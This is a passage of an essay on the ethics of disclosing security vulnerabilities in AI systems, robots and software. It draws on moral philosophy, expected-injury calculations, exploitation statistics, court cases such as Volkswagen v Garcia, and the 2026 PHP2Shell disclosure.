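Other companies might also learn from the publication how to build safer implants. A large enough benefit to future patients would change the utilitarian answer. A Kantian would still publish, but couldn't use that benefit to justify frightening today's patients. Kohno and colleagues reason this way in a companion case about stolen job applications. Studying the applications could protect many future applicants from a biased hiring system, but Kohno and colleagues conclude that under Kantian ethics the researchers may not use them against the wishes of the people who wrote them, because that would treat those people merely as a means.

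### When an attacker does the harm

A lab may object that if somebody uses its paper to crash a robot into a patient, the attacker did the harm. The law gives this some support. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a principle that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, if the two were not acting together and the second intended the harm or recklessly risked it. Versions of this principle exist in English and American law.

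Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, argues that a person can still be morally accountable for contributing to harm that someone else goes on to cause. In one example, an employee of a construction company negligently leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal drives it and damages property. If the vandal escapes, the victims may demand compensation from the employee. The vandal has behaved worse, but that does not cancel the employee's wrong. She has wronged him as well as the victims, by making his carelessness contribute to damage he never wanted.

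The argument covers only some of the labs whose work attackers use. Bazargan-Forward considers acts that are wrong because they risk enabling someone else's wrongdoing, and requires that the first person could have known of the risk. That describes a lab that posted working code to attract attention, but not one that published for good reasons and took care over what it included. The harm must also be one that would not have happened without the first act. If attackers would have found the same method a week later, the lab's paper may have made no difference, and Bazargan-Forward leaves such cases aside.

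The attacker's freedom to choose also affects the odds of harm. As Bazargan-Forward notes, the risk one person imposes through another is the chance that the other will act multiplied by the chance that the act will do harm. If a reader has a 10% chance of trying an attack, and an attempt has a 50% chance of injuring someone, the lab imposes a 5% risk of injury through that reader. But a lab publishes to many readers, and if a thousand of them each had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, at least one success would be almost certain.

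Philosophers disagree about whether helping an attacker counts as doing harm or allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Philippa Foot's influential account, in which a person does harm by starting a harmful sequence or keeping it going, and allows harm by removing a barrier to it or failing to stop it. Foot thought doing harm was generally harder to justify, because people's rights against interference are stronger than their rights to assistance.

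Publishing a method looks like removing a barrier, since the attackers' ignorance had protected the patients. Some people who remove barriers seem to do more than allow harm. If a firefighter sets up a net for a falling man and the man's enemy snatches it away, the enemy seems to have killed him. Jeff McMahan explains such cases partly by asking who provided the protection and whether it needed continued effort. Publication can be described in two ways that lead to different answers on his account. If the lab is ending its own secrecy, it might merely allow harm, because it provided that protection and had to maintain it. If the lab is removing the attackers' ignorance, it does harm, because that ignorance existed before the lab arrived and needed no upkeep.

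Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland avoid this problem by treating enabling harm as a separate category. They hold that people should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. This ranking fits vulnerability research better. A lab should sacrifice the most to keep its own tests from injuring anyone. It should give up a good deal, perhaps the most impressive part of a paper, to avoid equipping attackers, and somewhat less to warn people about dangers it had no part in. Jonathan Bennett would reject the ranking, because he thought the difference between doing and allowing had no moral weight in itself. He also rejected the excuse that someone who could have prevented a harm, and didn't, had nothing to do with it.

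A lab that has published may owe more than one that has only made a discovery. Suppose someone put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it this afternoon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanna's discussion suggests that the poisoner must give the warning, even if they could use the time to save five other people from drowning. But the poisoner may not run over an innocent person to deliver it. A lab that published in good faith is far less guilty than a poisoner. Still, if attackers begin using its method, the lab should put warning their targets ahead of its next project, and it may not expose a new group of people in the process.

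### Makers, strangers and the cost of warning

Many of these duties belong to the maker alone. The maker built the system, usually profits from it, can repair it and often knows the customers, so it should bear most of the expense. But the maker's responsibility does not cancel the lab's. In Bentham's example, a man sees someone carrying a lit candle into a room scattered with gunpowder and does not warn him. Both he and whoever scattered the gunpowder are to blame.

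Medical researchers face the same question when they notice a danger that their study didn't cause. *Environmental Health Research and the Observer's Dilemma* cites the Belmont Report, the American statement of research ethics from the 1970s, in support of a duty to act. Under the report's principle of beneficence, researchers should promote people's well-being as well as avoid harming them, and a danger can affect well-being whether or not the research caused it. A lab can often meet this duty by telling the product's maker and checking that a warning goes out. If the maker has closed, as in Scenario A, or doesn't know who uses the product, the lab has more to do.

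A more serious difficulty is that the lab has no relationship with the cleaner. Researchers who scan the brains of apparently healthy volunteers find something unexpected in about 3% of them, and Nix describes four reasons the researchers should tell the volunteer. Miller and colleagues appeal to the professional relationship between researcher and volunteer. Rangel points out that volunteers partly entrust their health to the researchers. Graham and colleagues argue that publicly funded researchers act for the state and owe people basic care. Koplin and colleagues rely on a duty of easy rescue. The cleaner has no professional relationship with the lab and has entrusted nothing to it, but the duty of easy rescue applies between strangers.

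Nix argues that easy rescue covers less than Koplin and colleagues think. The rescuer must be virtually certain that the rescue will require little sacrifice, place little burden on the endangered person and do that person good. Brain scans rarely meet these conditions. In one set of 1,000 scans, 21 contained a potentially serious lesion. Radiologists found all 21 but raised 158 false alarms. Radiographers, who take the images but have less training in reading them, flagged 66 scans and were right about five. False alarms cause anxiety and unnecessary tests, and can affect finances and access to insurance. Even when a finding is correct, doctors may not know whether to treat it.

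Telling someone to unplug a vacuum whose camera strangers can access meets all of Nix's conditions. But telling a patient about a vulnerability in an implant that nobody can repair may cause fear and bring no benefit. Nix concludes only that the duty of easy rescue doesn't settle what researchers should do in such cases, not that they should keep quiet. The right to decide is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the news being good for the people who receive it. A Kantian thinks people have this right against strangers as well as their own doctors.

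A lab's duty to warn people can have limits. If every discovery required a lab to find and warn everyone at risk, some labs might stop looking for vulnerabilities, and the public would be less safe. Hausman considers a similar worry about research review boards, which might be unable to function if they had to investigate every effect on outsiders. He answers that general rules could limit the task, for instance by leaving out people whom the research doesn't directly affect. The US bioethics commission that Nix cites did not require researchers to search for findings outside the purpose of their study. By the same reasoning, a lab has to warn people about what it has found but need not test every robot in the building.

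The risk of a lawsuit could deter labs from warning people more than the effort involved. Kohno and colleagues leave for discussion a variation in which a company would start work on a patch after a private report but also sue the researchers. The lead researcher is a doctoral student who couldn't graduate until the lawsuit ended. A duty to strangers can require some sacrifice, but a student shouldn't have to bear that one alone when a university with its own lawyers could make the report.

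### Bystanders to medical research

Medical studies can also endanger people who never joined them. In some HIV cure studies, volunteers pause their treatment and may infect their sexual partners. Eyal (2019) reported in *Removing One Barrier to Protecting Sex Partners in HIV Remission Studies* that researchers had adopted only some of the safeguards he and other specialists recommended, and suggested that a misunderstanding among sponsors was partly responsible.

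Hausman builds on a 2005 article by the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman, *Medical research, risk, and bystanders*, which documented risks of this kind. A volunteer in a vaccine trial might infect a relative. Researchers in the Tuskegee study left men's syphilis untreated, which put the men's partners at risk. Kimmelman later used nanomedicine research to show that research ethics has trouble dealing with risk in new fields.

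American regulations do little for these bystanders. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* says they set no specific limit on the risk to bystanders and do not require their consent, even when researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a contagious disease. It also cites Holly Fernandez Lynch's argument that this is hard to reconcile with the moral equality of bystanders and participants. Fernandez Lynch's *Minimal or reasonable?* (2020) considers how strict the limit on risks to bystanders should be. *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, UW Medicine's report on a *Science* commentary led by the bioethicist Seema Shah, says "no one is on the hook" for reducing those risks.

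Hausman explains why bystanders may need stronger protection than volunteers. A volunteer has usually heard about the risk and agreed to it, and may get some benefit in return. A bystander often can't refuse, so researchers need other, stricter safeguards. A hospital visitor hit by the robot during a lab's test would be in much the same position as the partner of an HIV volunteer, and so would patients hurt when the lab's scan of the internet crashes hospital insulin pumps, as in another of Kohno and colleagues' invented cases.

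The comparison is weaker for publication. Hausman separates the risks of carrying out research from the risks of its findings, as when genetic research reveals something damaging about a volunteer's relatives. American review boards don't have to consider the second kind of risk, even to the volunteers themselves. When the US Office for Human Research Protections planned a 2021 workshop session on third parties, it expressly left out people whose risks came from the knowledge gained (OHRP, 2021). An attacker who learns a method from a lab's paper creates that kind of risk.

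Hausman takes such risks seriously, but he thinks representative institutions should decide how to distribute them, because one university's board can't speak for everyone affected. Bystander ethics therefore gives labs a good reason to protect people who never agreed to a risk, but it doesn't establish how much risk a publication may create. What a lab should do also differs from what HIV researchers should do, because they create a danger when they pause treatment and can often reach a partner through the volunteer. The robot's vulnerability existed before the lab found it, and the lab may have no way to reach the hospital's visitors.

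### Labs that build AI or profit from findings

A company that finds a vulnerability in its own AI product owes more than an independent lab that finds the same one. Because the company released the product, warning the people affected would prevent its own earlier conduct from harming them. It can also repair the model, and it usually has a list of customers, which makes them easier to warn. An independent lab with three employees may have to rely on a public notice.

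If the vulnerability is in a rival's product, the company did not create the danger, and its duties are closer to those of an independent lab. But it has a commercial reason to exaggerate, since frightened customers may switch to its product. Kohno and colleagues advise researchers to state any interest they have in the outcome before deciding what to do, and suggest including it in the paper. Independent labs should state their interests too, because a dramatic finding can bring them grants and attention.

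Money also affects what fairness requires. A lab that earns a bounty or wins security contracts through a discovery has profited from a weakness that exposed other people, and can reasonably spend some of that money on reaching them. A lab that earns nothing may owe them less outreach, but it has the same duty not to equip attackers, since leaving out working code is usually a small sacrifice. Public funding may also increase what a lab owes, if Graham and colleagues are right that publicly funded researchers act for the state.

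Labs that are paid to test a product sometimes have to promise secrecy. Kohno and colleagues describe a company employee who reviews a confidential conference paper and discovers a serious vulnerability in the employer's product. A utilitarian would tell the employer because millions of users could suffer serious harm, while a Kantian would keep the promise of confidentiality because confidential review could not exist without such promises. A lab that signs a secrecy agreement before it starts testing risks the same conflict. The people it may later need to warn never agreed to its silence, so the lab should negotiate an exception for serious danger to them before accepting payment.

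## Weighing publication against the harm it may cause

A lab that accepts these duties still has to decide whether to publish. It can start by estimating how many people each choice would injure:

expected injuries = people exposed × chance of attack × chance of injury if attacked + injuries from the response

The last term covers response harm, such as injury to a patient who gives up a useful device. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

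Suppose 10,000 people rely on devices with the same vulnerability. If the lab stays silent, each person faces a 2% chance of attack, and 5% of attacks cause an injury, so silence leads to 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 injuries. Publication raises the chance of attack to 30%, but the maker has a patch that fully protects anyone who installs it. If 60% of users install it, 4,000 people are still exposed and 60 of them are injured. If 98% install it, 200 are still exposed and 3 are injured.

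Publication and silence come out equal when uptake is about 93%. Leaving response harm aside, the break-even point is

1 − (chance of attack under silence ÷ chance of attack after publication),

which here is 1 − 2/30. The chance of injury cancels out because it is the same on both sides. To compare the two choices, the lab doesn't need to know how dangerous an attack is, only how much publication would increase attacks and how many people would install the patch.

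Response harm raises the uptake needed to make publication safer than silence. If four patients come to harm because the news leads them to stop using the device, uptake must be above 96%. If ten do, publication is no safer than silence even with perfect uptake.

The maker could also patch quietly, by sending out the fix as a routine update without mentioning the vulnerability. Fewer attackers would hear about it, but some compare new versions of software with old ones to see what changed. Owners would have less reason to install the update quickly. Suppose a quiet patch reaches 80% of devices and the chance of attack on the rest rises to 6%.

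| Choice | Patch uptake | Chance of attack if unpatched | Expected injuries | Risk of injury to each unpatched person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, no patch | 0% | 2% | 10 | 0.1% |
| Quiet patch | 80% | 6% | 6 | 0.3% |
| Publication, low uptake | 60% | 30% | 60 | 1.5% |
| Publication, high uptake | 98% | 30% | 3 | 1.5% |

On these figures, publication leads to fewer injuries than a quiet patch only if more than 96% of users then install the update, so quiet patching is reasonable when the lab doubts that uptake would be that high. But a quiet patch leaves 2,000 people unaware that the update they postponed was important. A hospital that delays routine updates to avoid interrupting care might have installed this one the same night had it known. The maker can reduce the problem by patching quietly first and letting the lab publish once most devices have the fix.

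### Who carries the remaining risk

If 98% of people install the patch, publication reduces the expected injuries from 10 to 3. However, all 3 are expected among the 200 people without the patch, whose risk of injury rises from 0.1% to 1.5%.

Someone who counts only injuries would publish. The 200 could object that the lab has made them much less safe in order to protect other people. The objection is weak if they ignored a clear warning and a free update that takes two minutes. It is much stronger if no one told them about the update, or if it requires a clinic visit, as it can for a pacemaker. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, who study information security, warn in the LSE Business Review that weaker, poorer or less sophisticated people may bear more of the burden of disclosure decisions. People without a regular doctor or a reliable internet connection are probably overrepresented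 among the 200.

Not publishing would spare 200 people a larger risk, but it would leave 9,800 people exposed to a smaller one that an update could remove. The 9,800 would also have reason to complain, although each has less at stake.

A lab therefore can't decide whether to publish from the totals alone. They can be enough to rule out publishing for now, since a lab that expects 60 injuries from publication and 10 from silence should not publish yet. When the lab expects fewer injuries from publication, it still has to consider what it can do for the people who would be worse off. It might delay until the maker has contacted them, or ask the maker to replace devices that can't take the update.

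The calculation is also easy to manipulate. Kohno and colleagues warn researchers against using an ethical framework to justify something they have already decided to do. A lab eager to publish can assume 98% uptake, and a maker that opposes publication can assume 60%. Both should say where their figures come from and whether the answer changes if those figures are wrong.

### Does publication increase attacks?

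The most direct evidence is old. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used records from 14 honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract attackers. Attacks on honeypots are easier to identify because honeypots have no legitimate users. The team checked the traffic from nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003 for attacks on 328 software vulnerabilities, and found attempts to use only 44 of them.

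The team first compared changes in attacks on published vulnerabilities with changes in attacks on those still secret, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per day on each decoy. The calculation appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on published, unpatched vulnerabilities fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two periods in January 2003, but the team counted this as a rise. Correcting the error reduces the estimate to about 0.25. A second method, which the team preferred, controlled for lasting differences between vulnerabilities and gave an increase of about 0.11. Publication probably increased attacks, but by an uncertain and fairly small amount.

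The study also suggests that a patch can help attackers. Releasing one for a vulnerability that had been secret added between 0.25 and 0.28 attacks per day, although the lower estimate could easily be due to chance. The first attack came an average of 16 days after an announcement with a patch, compared with 40 days after one without. Arora and colleagues conclude that patches give attackers information they can use to build tools. This is a reason to doubt that releasing a patch without an announcement keeps the vulnerability secret. The evidence is indirect, however, because the team counted a vulnerability as published once its patch was out, so they could not separate the effect of the patch from that of the announcement.

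Ransbotham and Mitra used far more data in the study summarised in their LSE article, analysing 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared full disclosure, in which the finder tells everyone at once, with coordinated disclosure. Attacks began sooner and spread faster after full disclosure, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. The researchers infer that full disclosure also led firms to protect themselves faster, since attackers give up on methods that no longer work. Full disclosure had a larger effect on attacks when people were reporting more vulnerabilities overall.

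Their result doesn't show that publication is harmless. Both groups of vulnerabilities eventually became public, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of keeping a vulnerability secret permanently. The alerts also count attempted attacks rather than harm. An attempt that fails on a patched computer might have succeeded before the patch. Owners of devices that can't be patched would face the early attacks without the protection that later ended them.

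Neither study measured attacks on people's bodies or homes, and honeypots can't detect an attacker targeting a particular person. A lab worried about an abusive partner using a vulnerability in a home robot has little reason to be reassured by a small average increase in attacks on decoys.

### How soon attackers act

VulnCheck, a company that tracks attackers' use of vulnerabilities, has published more recent figures on when attacks begin. It compares the date of the first evidence of an attack with the date the vulnerability entered CVE, the standard public catalogue. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 vulnerabilities whose first known attack came to light in 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day they entered CVE, up from 23.6% in 2024. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 such vulnerabilities for the first half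 of 2026, and the share fell to 23.43%.

In about a quarter of the cases, attackers already had the method by the time it was published, so silence had not kept it from them. In the rest, the first known attack came after publication, though it might have happened anyway. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

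Figures from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, look more alarming. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average time to exploit of 63 days in 2018. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025, which means that attackers on average acted a week before the maker released a patch. This is compatible with VulnCheck's median of 80 days, because Mandiant measures from the patch and VulnCheck from the catalogue entry, and because a few attacks that begin months early can pull an average below zero while barely changing a median.

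All these figures leave out the great majority of vulnerabilities, which nobody is known to have attacked. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that only about 6% of published vulnerabilities have ever shown signs of exploitation. Fewer than 5% of those reached more than a tenth of organisations worldwide. The invented 30% chance of attack is very pessimistic for ordinary software. If publication only doubled the chance, from 2% to 4%, it would break even at 50% uptake instead of 93%.

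A lab should not simply replace the 30% with 6%, though. Cyentia's figure is the share of vulnerabilities that anyone has attacked, while the calculation requires the chance that a particular person will be attacked. Many catalogue entries are of little interest to attackers or hard to exploit, so a lab that publishes working code for a popular robot should expect it to attract more interest than the average entry.

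### When AI can find the same flaw

If AI makes others more likely to find the same vulnerability, staying silent becomes riskier. If the chance of attack under silence in the example were 15% instead of 2%, silence would lead to 75 injuries, and publication would break even at 50% uptake.

In April 2026, open-source developers argued on a security mailing list about whether to embargo vulnerabilities found with language models. Jeremy Stanley, whose projects were struggling with a flood of reports from people using these models, was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a vulnerability that a model had found. If so, an embargo would be pointless. He also worried that AI companies might train on researchers' prompts and so help later users find the same vulnerability.

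Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that the answer depends on how the finder discovered the vulnerability. Almost anyone could find one that turns up when a small free model runs on a home computer, but fewer people could find one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Dahlman added that AI has made vulnerabilities easier to find without making them equally easy to fix, and that abandoning embargoes wouldn't get fixes out any sooner. He was less worried about training data, because the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days and training a large model takes much longer.

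Both men were giving opinions, and neither offered a measured rate of rediscovery. Data on attacks provide an indirect check. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of real attacks on 14 of 1,061 catalogued vulnerabilities discovered with AI tools (1.3%). Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to secure their software. VulnCheck could trace only 126 of these to catalogue entries, one of which attackers had used. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that frontier models currently seem more likely to help defenders strengthen software than help attackers find weaknesses first.

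That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that rediscovery is rare. Many of the vulnerabilities are recent, so attackers have had little time to use them. Attackers could also have found some of the thousands of uncatalogued ones without anyone noticing.

A lab can get better evidence of how easily others could find a vulnerability it has discovered by giving the same software to a cheaper, widely available model without hints. If the model finds the vulnerability quickly, the lab should assume that others can too, and prefer a short embargo. The lab should run the test on its own computers if possible, so that it doesn't send the vulnerability to another company.

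### When knowledge helps defenders more

The calculation shows that publishing a finding can be good or bad, but not which kinds of findings are usually good to publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) addresses this by comparing how much attackers and defenders gain from the same knowledge.

Attackers gain little from a published method if they would have learned it anyway or can't use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the method but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Who falls within that range depends on what the lab publishes. An original idea helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while working code helps people with almost no skill.

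Defenders gain most when several conditions hold:

- They didn't already know about the problem.
- Publication gets more people working on a solution.
- An effective solution exists.
- It is cheap to spread to everyone who needs it.

Software vulnerabilities often meet these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, and downloaded software often updates itself. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a given vulnerability on their own, so secrecy achieves less. This explains why computer security has a tradition of openness, and why the tradition may not suit other fields.

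Computer security's customs for publishing vulnerabilities are a poor fit for locks. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Landlords couldn't fix the flaw with a software update, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility, although publishing such a method was not unusual in his field.

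Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the weaknesses exploited by AI misuse are often harder to fix than software flaws. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, they exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice. No update can remove that habit, and most people wouldn't want to lose it. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require monitoring calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that once a detector had filtered its output, the remaining articles were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

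They are mostly concerned with AI as a tool for attacking people, so their conclusion applies less directly to safety labs, which often report flaws in AI systems that the makers can change. Publishing a flaw in the hospital delivery robot looks much like an ordinary software disclosure if the maker can add a sensor that stops the wheels near people, but more like the master key case if the only remedy is to take the robot off the wards.

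Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same result. If every group reasons this way, harmful work appears even though each group could have held back. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking what decision a researcher would want the whole field to make. A lab can follow this advice and still consider the facts of its case. For example, it could reasonably want every lab to publish a warning when a vulnerability is about to leak, because secrecy will soon protect no one.

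Their framework covers only security, and they say it should be one consideration among several. It leaves out how publication helps science, helps hold companies to account, and helps people harmed by flaws that involve no attacker.

### What naming companies can achieve

The Gender Shades audit found the best-known example of such a flaw. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, and they named the companies when they published the results. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for the Chinese service Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. For lighter-skinned men, no system's error rate was above 0.8%.

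In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the systems again. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. They also tested systems from two companies that the first audit had not named, and the error rates for the same group were 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos.

The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that public naming led the three companies to improve. The first audit didn't include Amazon or Kairos, so they may have improved too, from a worse start. A company can also improve its score on a known test more than its performance for real users.

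When a flaw gives attackers no method to copy, publishing it adds little to the risk, while silence leaves the affected group with a faulty system and no explanation. People may still respond to the publication in harmful ways, such as by closing a useful service. Unless that harm is severe, the lab should publish.

### A formula for deciding when to publish

Failure First, a project that studies attacks on embodied AI, has tried to turn such judgements into a score. Its formula is

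urgency = C × P × (1 − D/5) ÷ (1 + O).

A researcher rates four factors from 0 to 5. C is how serious the physical harm could be, and P is how close vulnerable systems are to being used near people. D is how well defenders can act on the finding, where 5 means a patch is available and the defence is trivial. O is how much operational detail the finding contains, from a general pattern to a fully reproducible attack.

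Above 8, the researcher should publish the general pattern immediately but normally withhold the attack details. Between 4 and 8, the researcher should notify affected parties before publishing. Between 1 and 4, the researcher should publish in the usual academic way, without the attack details. At 1 or below, the researcher should keep an internal record and has no duty to tell anyone outside the lab unless deployment changes.

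In one of the project's own examples, the general observation that a robot's useful abilities also make it dangerous scores 5 × 4 × 0.8 ÷ 1 = 16, so the researcher should publish at once. A set of specific attacks on robots scores 5 × 3 × 0.8 ÷ 5 = 2.4. These results are sensible because the general observation gives an attacker nothing to copy.

The formula gives the wrong result when a flaw is easy to fix. If a robot already deployed at scale has a vulnerability that could kill people, and a simple patch is available, C, P and D are all 5, so the urgency is 5 × 5 × 0 = 0. Under the formula, the researcher has no duty to warn hospitals that haven't installed the patch, even though a warning would do more good here than in almost any other case. In the expected-injury calculation, an easy patch is a reason to publish because it makes high uptake possible.

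Failure First contradicts its own formula. Its guidance is that urgency increases when a new defence becomes available, because defenders can then act, but the formula reduces the score whenever D rises.

The formula also leaves out novelty, although researchers rate it and the project's worked examples include the rating. A method that every criminal knows therefore gets the same score as one that only the lab knows. The framework also allows a researcher to publish specific attack instructions if the score is above 8 and there is a special justification. But a fully reproducible attack has an O of 5, so its score can't exceed 25 ÷ 6, or about 4.2, and the exception can never apply to the most detailed findings.

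The project describes its scoring as illustrative and says it has not tested whether different researchers would give the same ratings, so the scoring should be read as a proposal for discussion. The project's questions are more useful than its arithmetic, especially the question of whether anyone can act on a disclosure to reduce the risk. A lab could answer that question separately for the maker, the deployer and the public. For the robot with the easy patch, the lab would find that the maker already has what it needs and that the hospitals urgently need a warning.

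### How courts have weighed the same interests

In 2013, the English High Court had to choose between publication and secrecy in *Volkswagen v Garcia*. The researchers Flavio Garcia, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege had found a weakness in Megamos Crypto, a system that stops a car's engine from starting without the right key. They planned to present a paper in August that included the system's secret algorithm.

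The supply chain complicated their disclosure. According to Communications of the ACM (2013), the French company Thales created the algorithm and licensed it to EM Microelectronic, which built it into a chip. Delphi put the chip into immobilisers and sold them to Volkswagen and many other carmakers. The researchers told EM in November 2012, nine months before the planned publication. The customary notice for hardware is six months. EM reacted slowly, and Volkswagen learned of the paper only in May 2013 and went to court.

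On 25 June, Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction. He recognised "the high value of academic free speech" but set against it "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He also relied on the strength of the legal claim. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* explains that an English court should be very reluctant to stop a publication before trial unless the claimant is likely to win. The judge thought Volkswagen or Thales would probably succeed in a claim for breach of confidence, because the researchers had extracted the algorithm from a program called Tango Programmer and there was doubt about how its makers had obtained it. If the researchers had taken the algorithm from the chip itself, he might have decided differently.

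The ruling's estimate of harm has gaps. The harm depended on how many more thieves would be able to steal cars after publication, and some may already have had the means. According to Bitdefender, the researchers claimed that the program containing the algorithm had been on the internet since 2009. The court also heard that reverse engineering the chip would cost about €50,000, which a gang stealing luxury cars could probably afford. But drivers couldn't fix their immobilisers with a software download. After publication they would have known to buy a steering lock, but it might also have helped thieves who lacked the skill to find the weakness themselves. The judge had good reason to be cautious about publishing the algorithm, but less reason to think that secrecy was keeping the cars safe.

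A Dutch court had reached the opposite result five years earlier. Researchers at Radboud University Nijmegen had found serious weaknesses in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in Dutch and London public transport cards, and its maker, NXP, sued to stop their paper. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) says that its researchers told the government and NXP in March and withheld the details while planning to publish in October. The court found that they had acted with due care. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008), the court held that NXP had to show convincingly that a pressing social need justified restricting freedom of expression. It also held that any damage would come from NXP's defective chip, not from the paper.

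That last argument does not settle the ethical question, because a defective chip and a published method can both contribute to the same fraud. NXP also said that some customers would need years to replace their systems, so many of them would still be exposed when the paper came out. But the likely harm was mostly fare fraud, which is easier to bear and repair than an injury, and the public had an interest in knowing that a system it paid for was insecure.

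The Megamos paper finally appeared in 2015 (King and Henderson, 2015, *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair*). Verdult said the final version left out a single sentence, which described one component of the calculation. Before suing, Volkswagen had asked the researchers to publish the paper without the sensitive codes, and they had refused.

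## Who is told first, and how much they are told

Volkswagen heard about the Megamos weakness six months after the chip's manufacturer did, and drivers heard even later. In every coordinated disclosure, some people hear before others. In October 2026 the order mattered for much of the web, because the vulnerabilities were in PHP, a free programming language used by about 70% of websites.

### The PHP disclosure

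According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a PHP developer noticed signs of the problem in 2024 while fixing something an outside audit had found. If a request used up PHP's memory allowance at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody then knew how to turn this into an attack. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team made decisions by consensus and struggled to agree, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which pays some of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

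On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects find and repair flaws. On 11 August Calif reported a way to run commands on a PHP server without logging in. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. The security company Wiz found it independently and reported it on 24 August, a sign that attackers might find it too.

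The repair took until October. The Foundation's security staff made it their first priority and eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. Meanwhile, other organisations heard about the vulnerabilities in confidence. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others with helping to prepare protections before disclosure. Chainguard, which distributes secured copies of open-source software, received the patch itself so that its customers could update as soon as the news came out.

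The maintainers planned to release the patch on Thursday 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, the catalogue numbers of the two vulnerabilities, nicknamed PHP2Shell, began circulating on forums. A catalogue number doesn't reveal how an attack works, but Clint Gibler, who leads cyber research at OpenAI, said that people everywhere immediately started hunting for the flaws and trying to write attacks (quoted in TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop*, 2026). A forum user who broke the embargo later said they hadn't known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

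The maintainers moved the release forward to Wednesday. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies spread before it could delete the original. At 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, Chainguard released software containing the fix. Attackers could then study the fix while everyone else waited for the official release, which came about six hours later, at 13:40 UTC. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) takes that time from a joint statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency.

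Many organisations took their websites down while they patched. More than 30 British government services went offline, as did government sites in the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and France. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also limited access.

The feared attacks mostly did not happen. On the evening of the release, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) listed reports of attempts but no clear evidence of how many had succeeded. The first confirmed successful attack hit decoy servers belonging to the researcher Adel Karimi, according to Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026). The attacker made the server reveal part of its memory, then used addresses from that memory to run code. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation in late October. Whittaker's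 *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) judged on 30 October that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described on 4 November an exploit that "ravages servers", which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

Site owners who promptly installed the October patch still needed to watch for later updates. Two days after the patch's release, someone publicly disclosed another PHP vulnerability that allowed remote attacks, and PHP did not announce updates expected to fix it until 19 November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). By then, the vulnerability had been public for almost four weeks. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the updates fixed seven critical vulnerabilities, one of them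 left by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell.

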